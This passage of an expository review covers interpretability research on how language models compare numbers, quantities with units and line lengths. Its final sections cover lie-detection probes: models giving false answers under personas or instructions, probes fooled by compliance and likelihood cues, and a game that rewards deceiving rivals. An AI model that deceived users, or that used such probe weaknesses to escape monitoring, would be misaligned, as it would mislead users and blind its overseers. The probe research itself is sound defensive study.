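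Edit distance also contributed when Marjieh and colleagues repeated the test on three models with the numbers written in base 8 and base 4. For Llama 3.1 70B in base 10, numerical distance alone explained 0.78 of the variation and edit distance alone explained 0.11. In base 4 the figures were 0.34 and 0.37. For GPT-4o they were 0.43 and 0.36 in base 10, and 0.30 and 0.43 in base 4. A model that struggles to work out sizes in base 4 has little besides spelling to use, but the longer numerals may also explain part of the shift. In base 4, 999 becomes 33213, so edit distances can vary more.

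A decision task set the two distances against each other. For example, the model must choose between test tubes at 685 and 791 parts per million when the target is about 785. The second is much closer in value, but the first differs from the target in only one digit. With three-digit numbers, GPT-4o chose the tube with the more similar spelling in 0.02% of cases, Llama 3.1 70B in 11% and Llama 3.1 8B in 37%. With five-digit numbers, the rates rose to 0.4%, 19% and 47%. The 47% rate is hard to interpret because guessing would give 50%. Testing the smallest model on cases where the closer number also has the closer spelling would show whether it was choosing by spelling or guessing.

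### Size or number of digits?

All the evidence from activations comes from open models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters, mostly 7 to 9 billion, because outside researchers cannot inspect the activations of the leading commercial models.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Marjieh and colleagues trained one probe to predict the numerical distance between two numbers and another to predict their edit distance. The first probe's predictions correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance and at 0.39 with edit distance. The two distances correlate at 0.27, so if the probe's errors were unrelated to edit distance, the second correlation would have been only about 0.25 (0.92 × 0.27). The edit-distance probe mixed the two more, correlating at 0.65 with edit distance and at 0.53 with numerical distance. Some of this mixing may come from the probes, since the two distances were also correlated in their training data.

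Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of a single number. On artificial prompts that mixed ordinary numerals with scientific notation, a probe on Mistral-7B reached an *R*² above 0.998. This sounds conclusive, but the numbers had from 2 to 9 digits in equal proportions, and digit count alone predicts most of the variation in their logarithms. On a base-10 scale, the variance of the digit count is 5.25. If the numbers of each length are spread evenly over their range, the variance within a length is only about 0.07. A probe that read only the number of digits, or the exponent in scientific notation, would therefore score

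*R*² = 5.25/(5.25 + 0.07) ≈ 0.99

The typical error is more informative. A probe that used only the number of digits would have a median error of more than 50%, whereas the actual probe's was about 2.3%, so it must have used much more than the digit count.

*R*² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to 19% on numerals in arXiv papers. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers play more varied roles in papers and that a model may encode these in different subspaces. They also attribute the precision on artificial prompts to overfitting to a fixed format. Even on those prompts, a probe trained on ordinary numerals scored only 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation scored 0.34 on ordinary numerals. The near-perfect probe was trained on both, so its success does not show that the model uses one size signal for both notations.

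The models also failed to use information that a probe could read. Seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were 50% to 70% accurate on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger, while probes on their activations were 94% to 99% accurate. Part of the gap comes from the prompt, which contained one worked example. Llama 2 always chose the number in the same position as the example's answer, and the models improved when the prompt contained more examples. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, answered 94% of the questions correctly.

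### Extra distance at 10 and 100

Researchers can also test for an effect of length by checking whether activations change abruptly where numbers gain a digit. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the distances between the activations for different numbers in six models. In every model, the distance between 9 and 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average distance between neighbouring numbers. At 15, where the number of digits doesn't change, the ratio was close to 1.

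The effect also appears in pairs that don't include 10, such as 7 and 13, so anything unusual about 10 itself wouldn't fully explain it. For numbers from 4 to 20, Cacioli predicted the distance between two activation vectors from the difference between the numbers' logarithms, then added whether the pair straddled 10 as a second predictor. This raised the explained variation by 5 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. The effect was larger at 100 and almost absent at 150. Llama 3 showed it at 10 even though both 9 and 10 are single tokens in that model, so a change in the number of tokens can't be the whole cause.

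The digit count also slightly influenced the models' answers. Four of the six models were at least 99.9% accurate at choosing the larger number, but they were more confident when the two numbers had different digit counts, even when the ratio between the numbers was the same. In Llama 3, the gap between the scores of the two answers averaged 8.4 for pairs with different digit counts and 7.8 for pairs with the same digit count.

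In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 and found that differences in log size accounted for 55% to 63% of the variation in distances between activations, while differences in digit count accounted for only 8% to 15%. Weber's law is the rule that people notice a difference between two stimuli when it is a large enough proportion of their magnitude. A logarithmic scale has this property because pairs of numbers with the same ratio are equally far apart on it.

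### Better order in the layers that matter less

The logarithmic order is strongest in the later layers, but changing it had more effect at an earlier one. Cacioli fitted a direction for log size in Llama-3-8B and pushed the activations along it while the model compared amounts such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". The push had 4.07 times the effect of a push along a random direction at layer 5, where the order is still weak, but only 1.22 times at layer 23, where it is strongest.

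The result is suggestive at best. Even at layer 5 the probability of the answer moved by only 2.8 percentage points. Cacioli ran this test after the preregistered one failed because the models already compared digits almost perfectly, so the push could change little. The direction is also uncertain, since infinitely many directions fit 26 numbers perfectly in a space of 4,096 dimensions. In Mistral-7B the ratios were 2.85 and 2.29, a much weaker contrast.

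Cacioli's study of digit boundaries found a similar pattern in Llama 3, using a direction that separated the numbers below 10 from the rest. At layer 5, pushing along this direction changed the model's confidence about 70 times as much as a random push did. The absolute effect was far smaller in the middle and late layers. But the direction came from the numbers 4 to 20, in which every two-digit number is also larger than every one-digit number. A direction for size would separate the two groups equally well, so this intervention cannot show whether the model uses digit count. Writing the smaller numbers with decimals, such as 7.000, would break the link between length and size.

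### Is 90 cm longer than 1.2 m?

Quantities with units provide a cleaner conflict. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models which of two lengths or masses is larger. A model could convert both quantities to a common scale and compare the results, or it could compare the numerals and the units separately and then combine the two comparisons.

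Suppose the quantities are *r*₁*u*₁ and *r*₂*u*₂, and *s*(*u*) is the size of unit *u* in metres. In base-10 logarithms, the margin between them is

*M* = (log *r*₁ − log *r*₂) + (log *s*(*u*₁) − log *s*(*u*₂))

The first quantity is larger if the margin *M* is positive. For 90 cm and 1.2 m, the numerals contribute 1.875 to *M* and the units contribute −2, so *M* is −0.125 and 1.2 m is longer.

| Comparison | Difference between numerals | Difference between units | Margin | Longer |
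|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 cm, 1.2 m | 1.875 | −2 | −0.125 | 1.2 m |
| 130 cm, 1.2 m | 2.035 | −2 | 0.035 | 130 cm |
| 900 cm, 1.2 m | 2.875 | −2 | 0.875 | 900 cm |
| 3 cm, 1.2 m | 0.398 | −2 | −1.602 | 1.2 m |
| 90 m, 1.2 cm | 1.875 | 2 | 3.875 | 90 m |

In the first four rows, the first length has the larger numeral and the second has the larger unit. A model that used only these two facts would treat all four rows alike and get half wrong. The models did well when the margin was large, as in the third and fourth rows, so their answers must depend partly on how big the differences are. Most of their errors came when the margin was near zero, as in the first two rows.

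That pattern does not rule out conversion, because a model that converted units imprecisely would also get close comparisons wrong. But that model's errors should be fairly haphazard, while the errors of a model that combined rough comparisons should depend on which side has the larger numeral and which side has the larger unit.

Sasaki and colleagues therefore tried to predict how strongly each model preferred one answer to the other. The table gives *R*² for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. Close comparisons have a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, meaning the longer length is at most about 1.6 times the shorter.

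| Information used for the prediction | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Both lengths on a common scale, in coarse steps | 0.713 | 0.027 |
| Exact differences between numerals and between units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| The same differences, in coarse steps | 0.836 | 0.749 |
| Only which numeral and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

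The exact differences do little better than the converted lengths, as expected, since they add up to the same margin. A model that added them exactly would never make a mistake. Making the differences coarse improves the prediction, especially in close comparisons. When a close comparison uses different metric units, the side with the larger unit always has the smaller numeral, because neighbouring units differ by a factor of at least 10. The model's preference in these cases follows which side has the larger unit and which has the larger numeral, although this doesn't determine the right answer.

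On the full set, some of the advantage might arise because the model's confidence levels off once the margin is large, which would make any straight-line prediction from the margin fit badly. This would not explain the result for close comparisons.

The other models, including Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters, showed the same general pattern. But the simplest version of the account, which considers only which numeral and which unit is larger, gave no useful predictions for close comparisons between metric and imperial lengths. This makes sense for units such as the yard and the metre, which differ by only 9%. The models also tended to be less accurate when comparing lengths across the two systems than within one.

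### Exchanging the differences between prompts

The regressions show that the model's comparison is coarse, but they don't show whether it uses differences or converted lengths. Sasaki and colleagues used interchange interventions, the patches described earlier that test an explicit causal hypothesis, to decide between these two possibilities. For each hypothesis, they searched for subspaces that behaved like its variables, then replaced each subspace's contents with those from a different donor prompt.

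Suppose the first donor compares 90 cm with 1.2 m and the second compares 5 km with 8 m. If the subspaces hold the two differences, the patched model receives the numeral difference from the first donor (1.875) and the unit difference from the second (3). The total is positive, so the model should choose the first quantity in its own prompt. If the subspaces instead hold converted lengths, the model receives 0.9 m as the first length and 8 m as the second, so it should choose the second quantity.

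The researchers balanced the tests so that a patch with no effect would score 50%. In Qwen3-4B-Base, patches based on differences produced the predicted answer 88% of the time at layer 8 and 94% at layer 20. At every layer tested, patches based on converted lengths did better than chance but worse than those based on differences, as did patches that treated both numerals and both units as four separate variables. The order was the same in the other models and unit systems, and when the researchers cut the total size of the subspaces from 1,024 dimensions to 256.

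This is good evidence that differences between numerals and between units describe the signal better than converted lengths do. But the comparison may favour the differences, because the researchers made it at the last token of the second unit, where patches based on differences had worked best. A converted value for the first length might be easier to find at the first length's own tokens. The patches also don't show that the differences are coarse, because the prediction in each test came from their exact sum. The evidence for coarseness comes from the regressions. Sasaki and colleagues present their account as a description that predicts the model's behaviour, not as the only possible mechanism.

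The account also applies only to immediate answers. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a version that writes out its reasoning, often converts units explicitly. When asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted the first length to 45.97 mm and answered correctly.

### How one model compares two plain numbers

Researchers have traced more of the computation for numbers without units. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completes sentences such as "The maximum of 12 and 61 is". The model answered correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers.

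The activations for successive numbers lie along a curve, but the comparison depends largely on a single straight direction for each number. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's value to the position of the second. There the model adds the two values along nearly perpendicular directions, so a plane contains both:

**x** = *f*₁(*y*₁)**v**₁ + *f*₂(*y*₂)**v**₂

Here *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the numbers, **v**₁ and **v**₂ are the directions, and each *f* turns a number into a position along its direction. Individual units in layer 14 then respond to limited ranges of the two numbers, and units in layer 15 combine these responses into a signal that indicates which number is larger. Freezing 12 of these units greatly reduced the effect of patching the plane.

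Patching the first number's direction produced the expected answer in 94% of tests. In one test, the researchers took the reading from a prompt that compared 99 with 61 and inserted it into a prompt that compared 12 with 61. The model answered "12". The patch made the model choose the first number as the larger one, but the model still wrote that number as "12" rather than "99".

This sequence may explain why Cacioli's interventions on late layers had so little effect. Once an attention head has copied a number elsewhere, changing the number at its original position doesn't change the copy. Llama 3 may work similarly, but Hindupur and colleagues traced the mechanism only in Qwen.

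Their experiments do not separate a number's size from its first digit. In each intervention experiment, the numbers all had the same number of digits but different first digits, so the first digit alone determined which was larger. The model ranked every two-digit pair correctly, so it must also use the second digit, but the patched direction might still depend mostly on the first. Pairs such as 98 and 102 would test this, because the larger number has the smaller first digit. The direction's reading should be slightly higher for 102 than for 98 if it tracks size, but much lower if it tracks the first digit.

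## Using a known mechanism to find the misleading cue: counting characters in a line

The tests so far began with a list of rival cues, so they could miss any cue not on the list. Researchers who know how a network computes its estimate can instead work out which inputs should make that computation fail. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, their employer.

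### When to break a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To continue such a text correctly, a language model has to predict a newline whenever the next word would not fit. Whether it fits depends on the length of the line so far, the maximum width and the length of the next word, all in characters. The model receives the text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, each represented by an arbitrary number, so its input contains none of these lengths.

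In the study's main example, lines hold up to 50 characters, and the last one, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", takes ten characters with its space and full stop, so it belongs on a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits. The researchers also wrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, and at every width Haiku predicted the newlines with high probability by the third line.

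The researchers first looked for the mechanism using only probes and patches. They made little progress because they were probing for the wrong quantities, such as a blend of position and line width. They then split the activations into sparse features, which revealed separate signals for the number of characters so far, the line width and the number of characters remaining.

Haiku stores the width of each finished line at the newline that ends it. Attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, compare this width with the number of characters so far in the current line. Each head responds most when a certain number of characters remain. One head alone would respond about equally to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads that peak at different numbers can together distinguish the two. Near its final layers, the model represents the characters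 remaining and the length of the next word along almost perpendicular directions. A flat boundary through that space predicts, with an AUROC of 0.91, whether a newline comes next.

### The signal for the character count

A linear probe on an early layer predicts the number of characters since the last newline with an *R*² of 0.985. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. A curve keeps neighbouring counts distinct without needing enormous activations for the high ones. An attention head can also rotate a curve so that, for example, a count of 45 lines up with a width of 50, which is impossible with a straight line.

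Ablating the subspace that contains the curve substantially worsened Haiku's predictions only where the next token was a newline. Random subspaces of the same size served as the control. For a more precise test, the researchers changed the count at the end of the aluminum example. If **m**(*c*) is the average activation at count *c*, the patched activation is

**h**′ = **h** − **m**(42) + **m**(*c*)

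A count of 40 or less leaves room for the ten characters. The patch changed whether Haiku broke the line, even when it changed only the six-dimensional part.

This is good evidence that Haiku uses the signal, but the signal might not be purely a count of characters. A line that has reached 30 characters usually contains fewer tokens than one that has reached 42, so **m**(30) and **m**(42) also differ in the typical number of tokens. The patch would therefore have worked even if the signal were a token count. Some of the sparse features also depend on more than the character count. Three of them respond over the same stretch of the line, but one responds more on wide lines and another when the limit is near.

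### Tokens times four

A single attention head could in principle count characters exactly. A head divides a fixed amount of attention among earlier tokens and adds up what it copies from them, weighted by attention. Suppose that it gives each token since the newline a small share α and the rest to the newline itself. If it copies a token's length from each token and nothing from the newline, its output is

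α*c*₁ + α*c*₂ + … + α*c*ₙ = α × (characters since the newline)

where *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the token lengths. This works until the line has more than 1/α tokens and no attention is left to share.

Haiku's heads estimate the character count more roughly. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends only to the newline, which indicates that the line is still short. It then spreads its attention over a limited number of recent tokens. Once it no longer attends to the newline, the line must have at least a certain number of tokens, and the head contributes an estimate equal to that number times the typical token length, about four characters. It raises the estimate if the tokens it attends to are long and lowers it if they are short.

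In the more detailed 2026 archival version of the study, Gurnee and colleagues follow one head through these steps. For roughly the first four tokens, the head attends to the newline and favours counts of 5 to 20. Once it stops attending to the newline, it defaults to 40, the length of about eight tokens of five characters each, including spaces. Tokens shorter than four characters shift its output towards 10 to 35, and tokens of five or more shift it the other way. While its attention is moving away from the newline, it blends the two estimates.

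Other heads cover different distances from the newline. Together, five heads in the first layer predict the count with an *R*² of 0.93. The second layer repeats the procedure, starting from the first layer's estimate, and eleven heads across the two layers reach 0.97.

### Lines that should fool the count

This mechanism suggests an obvious rival cue, the number of tokens. In a simplified version with one correction for the whole line, let *n* be the number of tokens, *C* the number of characters and λ the strength of the correction, from 0 to 1. Then

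estimate = 4*n* + λ(*C* − 4*n*) = λ*C* + (1 − λ)4*n*

The cue weight of token number is therefore 1 − λ. The invented lines below all have 40 characters.

| Tokens in the line | True count | Estimate with no correction | Estimate with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens of 4 characters | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 tokens of 8 characters | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 20 tokens of 2 characters | 40 | 80 | 60 |

Suppose the limit is 50 characters. With λ = 0.5, the model would underestimate the length of the line of long tokens by 10 characters and tend to break it too late. It would estimate that the line of short tokens was past the limit when 10 characters were still free.

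The probe's *R*² of 0.985 does not rule out such errors. Suppose that the counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150, which gives a variance of about 1,875, and that token lengths average 4 characters with a standard deviation of 2.5. The average count is about 75, so the variance left after multiplying the number of tokens by four is about (75/4) × 2.5², or 117. A signal that tracked only the number of tokens would therefore score

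*R*² = 1 − 117/1,875 ≈ 0.94

With λ = 0.5 the errors are half as large and their variance is a quarter as large, which gives an *R*² of 0.984. The probe's score is compatible with a substantial cue weight for token number, but it doesn't show that Haiku's λ is 0.5, since ordinary noise could produce the same errors.

Neither Gurnee and colleagues nor the later studies of open models report a test on lines built to exploit this. In such a test, the earlier lines should contain ordinary prose, with unusual tokens only in the last line, because Haiku seems to measure line width by a method similar to the one it uses to count characters. If every line consisted of short tokens, the model would overestimate the width along with the count, and the two errors would largely cancel.

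Natural text offers many lines in which the number of tokens is a misleading cue to the number of characters. *ChunkRank* (2026) reports that one OpenAI tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, averages 5.15 characters per token on a passage in English, 4.32 in German and 3.46 in Hindi. A model that assumed four characters per token would therefore estimate the length of a 40-character line as about 31 characters in English and 46 in Hindi. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that the ratio also varies with the type of text and the tokenizer. These figures are not for Haiku's tokenizer, so an experimenter would have to measure its token lengths first.

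Changing the language of the last line also changes which word is likely to come next. A smaller edit would replace a common eight-letter word, which is usually one token, with a rare eight-letter word that the tokenizer splits into three tokens. The line gains two tokens but keeps the same number of characters, so the estimate should rise by 8(1 − λ). A frozen probe trained on decorrelated lines would then measure the cue weight directly.

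Token order is another cue to test. Each head corrects only for the tokens it attends to, so moving the long tokens from the start of a line to its end might change the estimate while the token and character counts stay the same. Other heads may correct for the tokens that one head misses, in which case the order would not matter.

### The string @@

Gurnee and colleagues did use the mechanism to construct a different conflict. They examined the counting heads on other kinds of text and found that some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one sometimes attend to the string @@ instead. This string appears in listings of code changes, where a pair of @@ marks encloses the line numbers of the changed passage and code can follow on the same line. A model might reasonably start its count after the marks.

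The researchers then inserted @@ into the aluminum example, which is unrelated to code, and kept the line lengths the same. The heads now attended to @@ as well as to the newline, and Haiku no longer predicted the line break correctly.

They tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions to find out whether any odd insertion would have the same effect. Half of the strings repeated a single character, but this made no clear difference. Without an insertion, the probability of a newline was 0.79. Most strings reduced it only moderately, and a newline usually remained the most likely prediction. A few, including @@, >>, }} and ||, reduced it much more. Most of these are used in code or as separators. The strings that disrupted the prediction most also tended to draw the most attention away from the newline.

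These comparisons make it unlikely that @@ works merely by being out of place. They are less conclusive about the heads' role, because code-like strings could also make a newline less likely by making the text look less like wrapped prose. A second version of the illusion partly addresses this problem. When the researchers asked Haiku which of two pieces of text was shorter, inserting @@ changed its answer, whichever option came first. If the text after @@ was longer than the other option, Haiku chose the other option as the shorter. Its answer therefore seems to depend on the length measured from @@, which a general expectation about newlines would not explain.

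An experimenter could test the role of the heads by leaving @@ in the text but restoring the heads' attention to what it was without the insertion. If the newline probability returned to about 0.79, the distraction would be the cause of the drop. Measuring the current count and the line width separately in the altered text would also show which of them changed. A count that started late in the current line would be too low, while one that started late in an earlier line would make the line width too small.

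### A false cue or a rule out of place?

In ordinary prose, the distance from the last newline equals the distance from the last mark where a count should start. The string @@ makes the two distances differ. If Haiku's signal is supposed to represent the length of the line, it depends partly on a misleading cue. If it is supposed to represent the length of the current stretch of text, starting the count at @@ may be correct in a code listing and wrong in a paragraph about metals.

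Gurnee and colleagues prefer the second description, which they call "mis-application of a learned prior", but they offer it only as one possible interpretation. They compare it to the way perspective cues can distort how long a line looks to people. The pattern across the 180 strings supports this interpretation, since the disruptive ones are mostly strings that mark boundaries in some context. The interpretation also implies that the response to @@ is useful in real code listings. One could test this by blocking the response there and checking whether the model's predictions get worse.

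Another useful test would make the surrounding text gradually more like a code listing. If the heads' attention to @@ rose steeply, the rule would depend on context and the prose example would be a marginal error. If it stayed the same, the heads would be responding to the string regardless of where it appears. The result would affect the repair, which could remove the response if the cue is always misleading but would have to make it more selective if the cue is sometimes right.

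### The count in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic have looked for the same signal in models with public weights. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters per line and measured how often each model predicted the newlines, then trained linear probes at each layer to predict the character count. The table gives the range for a model's family where newline accuracy for the individual model is unavailable.

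| Model | Newline accuracy | Best probe *R*² | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (family) | 0.491 | 18 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (family) | 0.363 | 6 |

Model size does not explain the differences. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7% of the newlines, far fewer than the smaller Pythia-410m did. T-Tech suspects that the training data matters more. A better probe score did not guarantee better line breaks. The two Pythia models have almost the same score but very different accuracies, and Gemma 3 breaks lines well although its character count is hard to read with a linear probe.

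In most of these models the count also forms a smooth curve, but the curve differs from Haiku's. It is clearest in later layers, never in the first two, and three dimensions usually capture nearly all of its variation. All the probe scores are below the 0.94 that the number of tokens alone would give in the earlier calculation, so they cannot show that these models track characters rather than tokens. The curve cannot show this either, because the average number of tokens rises smoothly with the number of characters.

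Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, added interventions on one open model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model broke lines an average of 13.5 characters too early over widths up to 300. Ablating the three main dimensions of the curve at layer 5 raised this error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters for lines of 150, while ablating random dimensions had no effect. They also built a second three-dimensional subspace from probes trained to read the count. Ablating this subspace had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters, even though the count could be read from it too.

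They then trained the early layers to arrange the counts along an ideal helix, without training the model on where to break lines. This reduced the average error to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for ordinary training on the task. But copying only the improved helix coordinates into the original model left the error at 12.9, so most of the benefit came from changes outside those three dimensions. The helix may partly reflect the range of counts the researchers chose. It completes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the 150-character lines they used to find it. An ideal helix explained 69% of the variation in its three dimensions for counts of 20 to 150 but only 18% for counts of 20 to 300.

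Todd and colleagues' error measure would miss half of the drift in the invented lines above. The test documents already contain newlines in the right places, so a model can break a line too early but never too late. As a result, only lines of short tokens could raise the error.

A larger model appears to use a similar mechanism for many tasks. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes three attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that respond more strongly as the model approaches the end of a sentence with a required word count. The same heads respond near the end of DNA sequences, table cells and tweets. In one experiment, the model read two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and then a third. When the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings were replaced with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters,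 the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The curves for target length and current position line up as they do in Haiku.

It is unclear which unit these heads count in. Dunefsky and colleagues describe the task as tracking how many tokens remain, but they set the length of sentences in words and of random strings in characters. The signals for the different tasks match at a roughly constant conversion rate, as expected if the heads count tokens in every task. Random strings with the same number of characters differ in how many tokens they contain, so the existing experiment could provide a conflict test. If the heads count tokens, the model should predict that a string that splits into many tokens will end after fewer characters.

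## Probes for truth, lying and being evaluated

A researcher has to define what counts as a language model lying, or recognising a prompt as a test, because there is no check for either comparable to counting characters to find the length of a line. The definition determines how to label the examples and which inputs count as cue conflicts.

### Whose beliefs make a statement a lie?

A chat model playing a medieval physician may say that bloodletting strengthens a feverish patient. If a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, the claim is a lie if we go by the assistant's usual beliefs, but not if we go by the physician's.

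In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues count any answer that contradicts the model's *default belief* as a lie, even if it suits the role the model is playing. The default belief is the answer the model consistently gives as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They sampled five such answers to each question and dropped questions on which the assistant got the facts wrong. They define lies this way for safety reasons, because a user receives the same falsehood whatever led the model to produce it.

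Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, label similar material the other way. They tested two earlier deception probes on sarcasm, games that call for wrong answers, characters with limited knowledge such as a medieval peasant, and deceptive lines that the model only recites or translates. They labelled all of these honest, but the probes often flagged them as deceptive. Flagging the recited lines is a false alarm on any reasonable definition, but whether flagging the peasant's false statements is one depends on the definition, because a probe for default belief ought to flag them.

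### Both answers under one prompt

Von Klinski and colleagues used 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a Party member from Orwell's *1984* and a Ptolemaic astronomer. A system prompt, an instruction given before the conversation, named each persona but didn't tell the model what to believe. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the assistant and once as a persona that disagrees with the facts. One of the researchers checked the 8,916 responses by hand.

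In this dataset, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt, so a probe can predict the label from the system prompt alone. The *shared-persona* control removes this cue by placing both answers after the persona prompt. A probe then has to distinguish the flat-earther's claim from the assistant's correction in the same context.

The researchers tested eight linear probes from earlier work, plus a version of one that they adapted to chat. The probes differ mainly in their training data:

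- The Marks/Bürger lie probe, the adapted one, learned from true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, placed in the assistant's turn.
- RepE learned from true statements that followed an instruction to be honest or untruthful.
- Did-You-Lie reads the model's activations as it answers that question about its previous reply.
- DolusChat learned from pairs of truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt.
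- The self-description probe compares "Yes" and "No" as answers to "Are you being deceptive?"

### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

True answers in such training data tend to be more likely under the model's own probabilities, to agree with the beliefs of the character the model is playing, and to comply with its instructions. In the original persona responses, for example, the honest answer was more likely in 83% of pairs. Von Klinski and colleagues built a conflict set for each of these three cues.

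In the likelihood set (200 examples), the model sees many rounds of a game that awards points for wrong answers, which makes the next wrong answer more likely than the right one. In the persona-belief set (200), the model plays someone who privately believes, say, that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt leaves the model free to agree or disagree. In the compliance set (400), the prompt might ask for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. Other prompts require parentheses, so the type of bracket does not predict the label.

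The table gives each probe's AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Each answer under its own prompt | Shared persona | Truth against likelihood | Truth against persona belief | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger lie probe | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| RepE | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
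| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Self-description | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe, with forced-opposite answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Eight of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.4 on the compliance set. The ninth, the self-description probe, scored higher, but this doesn't count as a success because it ranked every pair in the persona-belief set in the wrong order. It therefore behaves like an inverted truth signal.

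These are full conflicts, so a score near zero shows that compliance outweighed truth on these examples, but not by how much. DolusChat has the lowest compliance score in the table, but it scored 0.901 on shared personas, where the true answer also goes against the instruction to play the role. The likelihood set's prompts state the correct answer to each question before the model replies, so a probe could succeed by merely detecting agreement with that statement.

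The results also vary by model. On Gemma 4, five of the nine earlier probes scored above 0.5 on compliance, though two did so only slightly.

### Training on forced-opposite answers

The new probe's training data consists of equal parts affirmative statements, negated statements and *forced-opposite* questions. For example, the system prompt might tell the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both "Yes" and "No" as replies and labels them by their factual correctness. The obedient reply is labelled false, even though the models gave it over 99% of the probability, so a probe that tracked compliance or likelihood could not fit the labels.

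The perfect score on compliance is unsurprising, because the training data contains the same conflict in another form. The score of 0.976 on shared personas is better evidence, because the training data contains no personas. But changing which token the probe reads contributed about three times as much to that score's improvement as the forced-opposite answers did. The original Marks/Bürger probe, which read the last token of a bare statement, scored 0.607. Reading the marker that ends the assistant's turn raised this to 0.898. Adding the chat format lowered it slightly to 0.885, and adding forced-opposite answers raised it to about 0.976. On the compliance set, almost all of the improvement came from the forced-opposite answers.

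A probe can pass several conflict tests and still fail another. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 1.000 against likelihood, 1.000 against persona belief and 0.990 against compliance. It also scored 1.000 when each persona answer followed its own prompt, but only 0.171 on shared personas. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further misleading cues probably remain to be found. A probe built from the single question "Are you a helpful AI?" showed the opposite pattern on Gemma 4, scoring 0.257 against likelihood and 0.001 against persona belief, but 0.916 on shared personas.

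Unfamiliar text alone does not explain why Did-You-Lie failed under the shared-persona control, which attributes to the model words it would not have written there. The researchers checked this on Llama by placing both answers after the assistant prompt, which also gives the model one answer that it did not write in that context. Did-You-Lie then scored 0.991, compared with 0.328 under the shared persona.

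The new probe scored 0.978 under the assistant prompt, so it does not merely favour whichever answer defies the prompt. But the false answers in all of these sets are in the persona's voice, and a probe could use that as a cue. Questions on which a persona is right would separate voice from truth. A Ptolemaic astronomer who says the Moon circles the Earth is correct, and a probe for truth should rank that answer as highly as the assistant's. Such questions might also help with the new probe's weakest case, the British wizard on Gemma 3, where it scored 0.693.

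### When truth and the prescribed answer share a label

A conflict set can reveal that a probe learned the wrong property, but sometimes the training labels make two properties impossible to tell apart. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. It is a case of the problem described earlier, where a correlate equals the quantity on every input.

In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model's task is to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so neither letter consistently stands for 1. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. If one probe is trained to predict the truth and another to predict the prescribed answer, using only ally trials, the two probes are identical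 because they have the same inputs and labels.

With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so the positive cases for one are the negative cases for the other. For a single probe trained on ally trials and scored on rival trials, this gives

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

A probe that scores 0.006 for truth therefore scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe for the prescribed answer would produce this result, so the low truth score alone is not evidence that a deceptive model has hidden or erased the truth.

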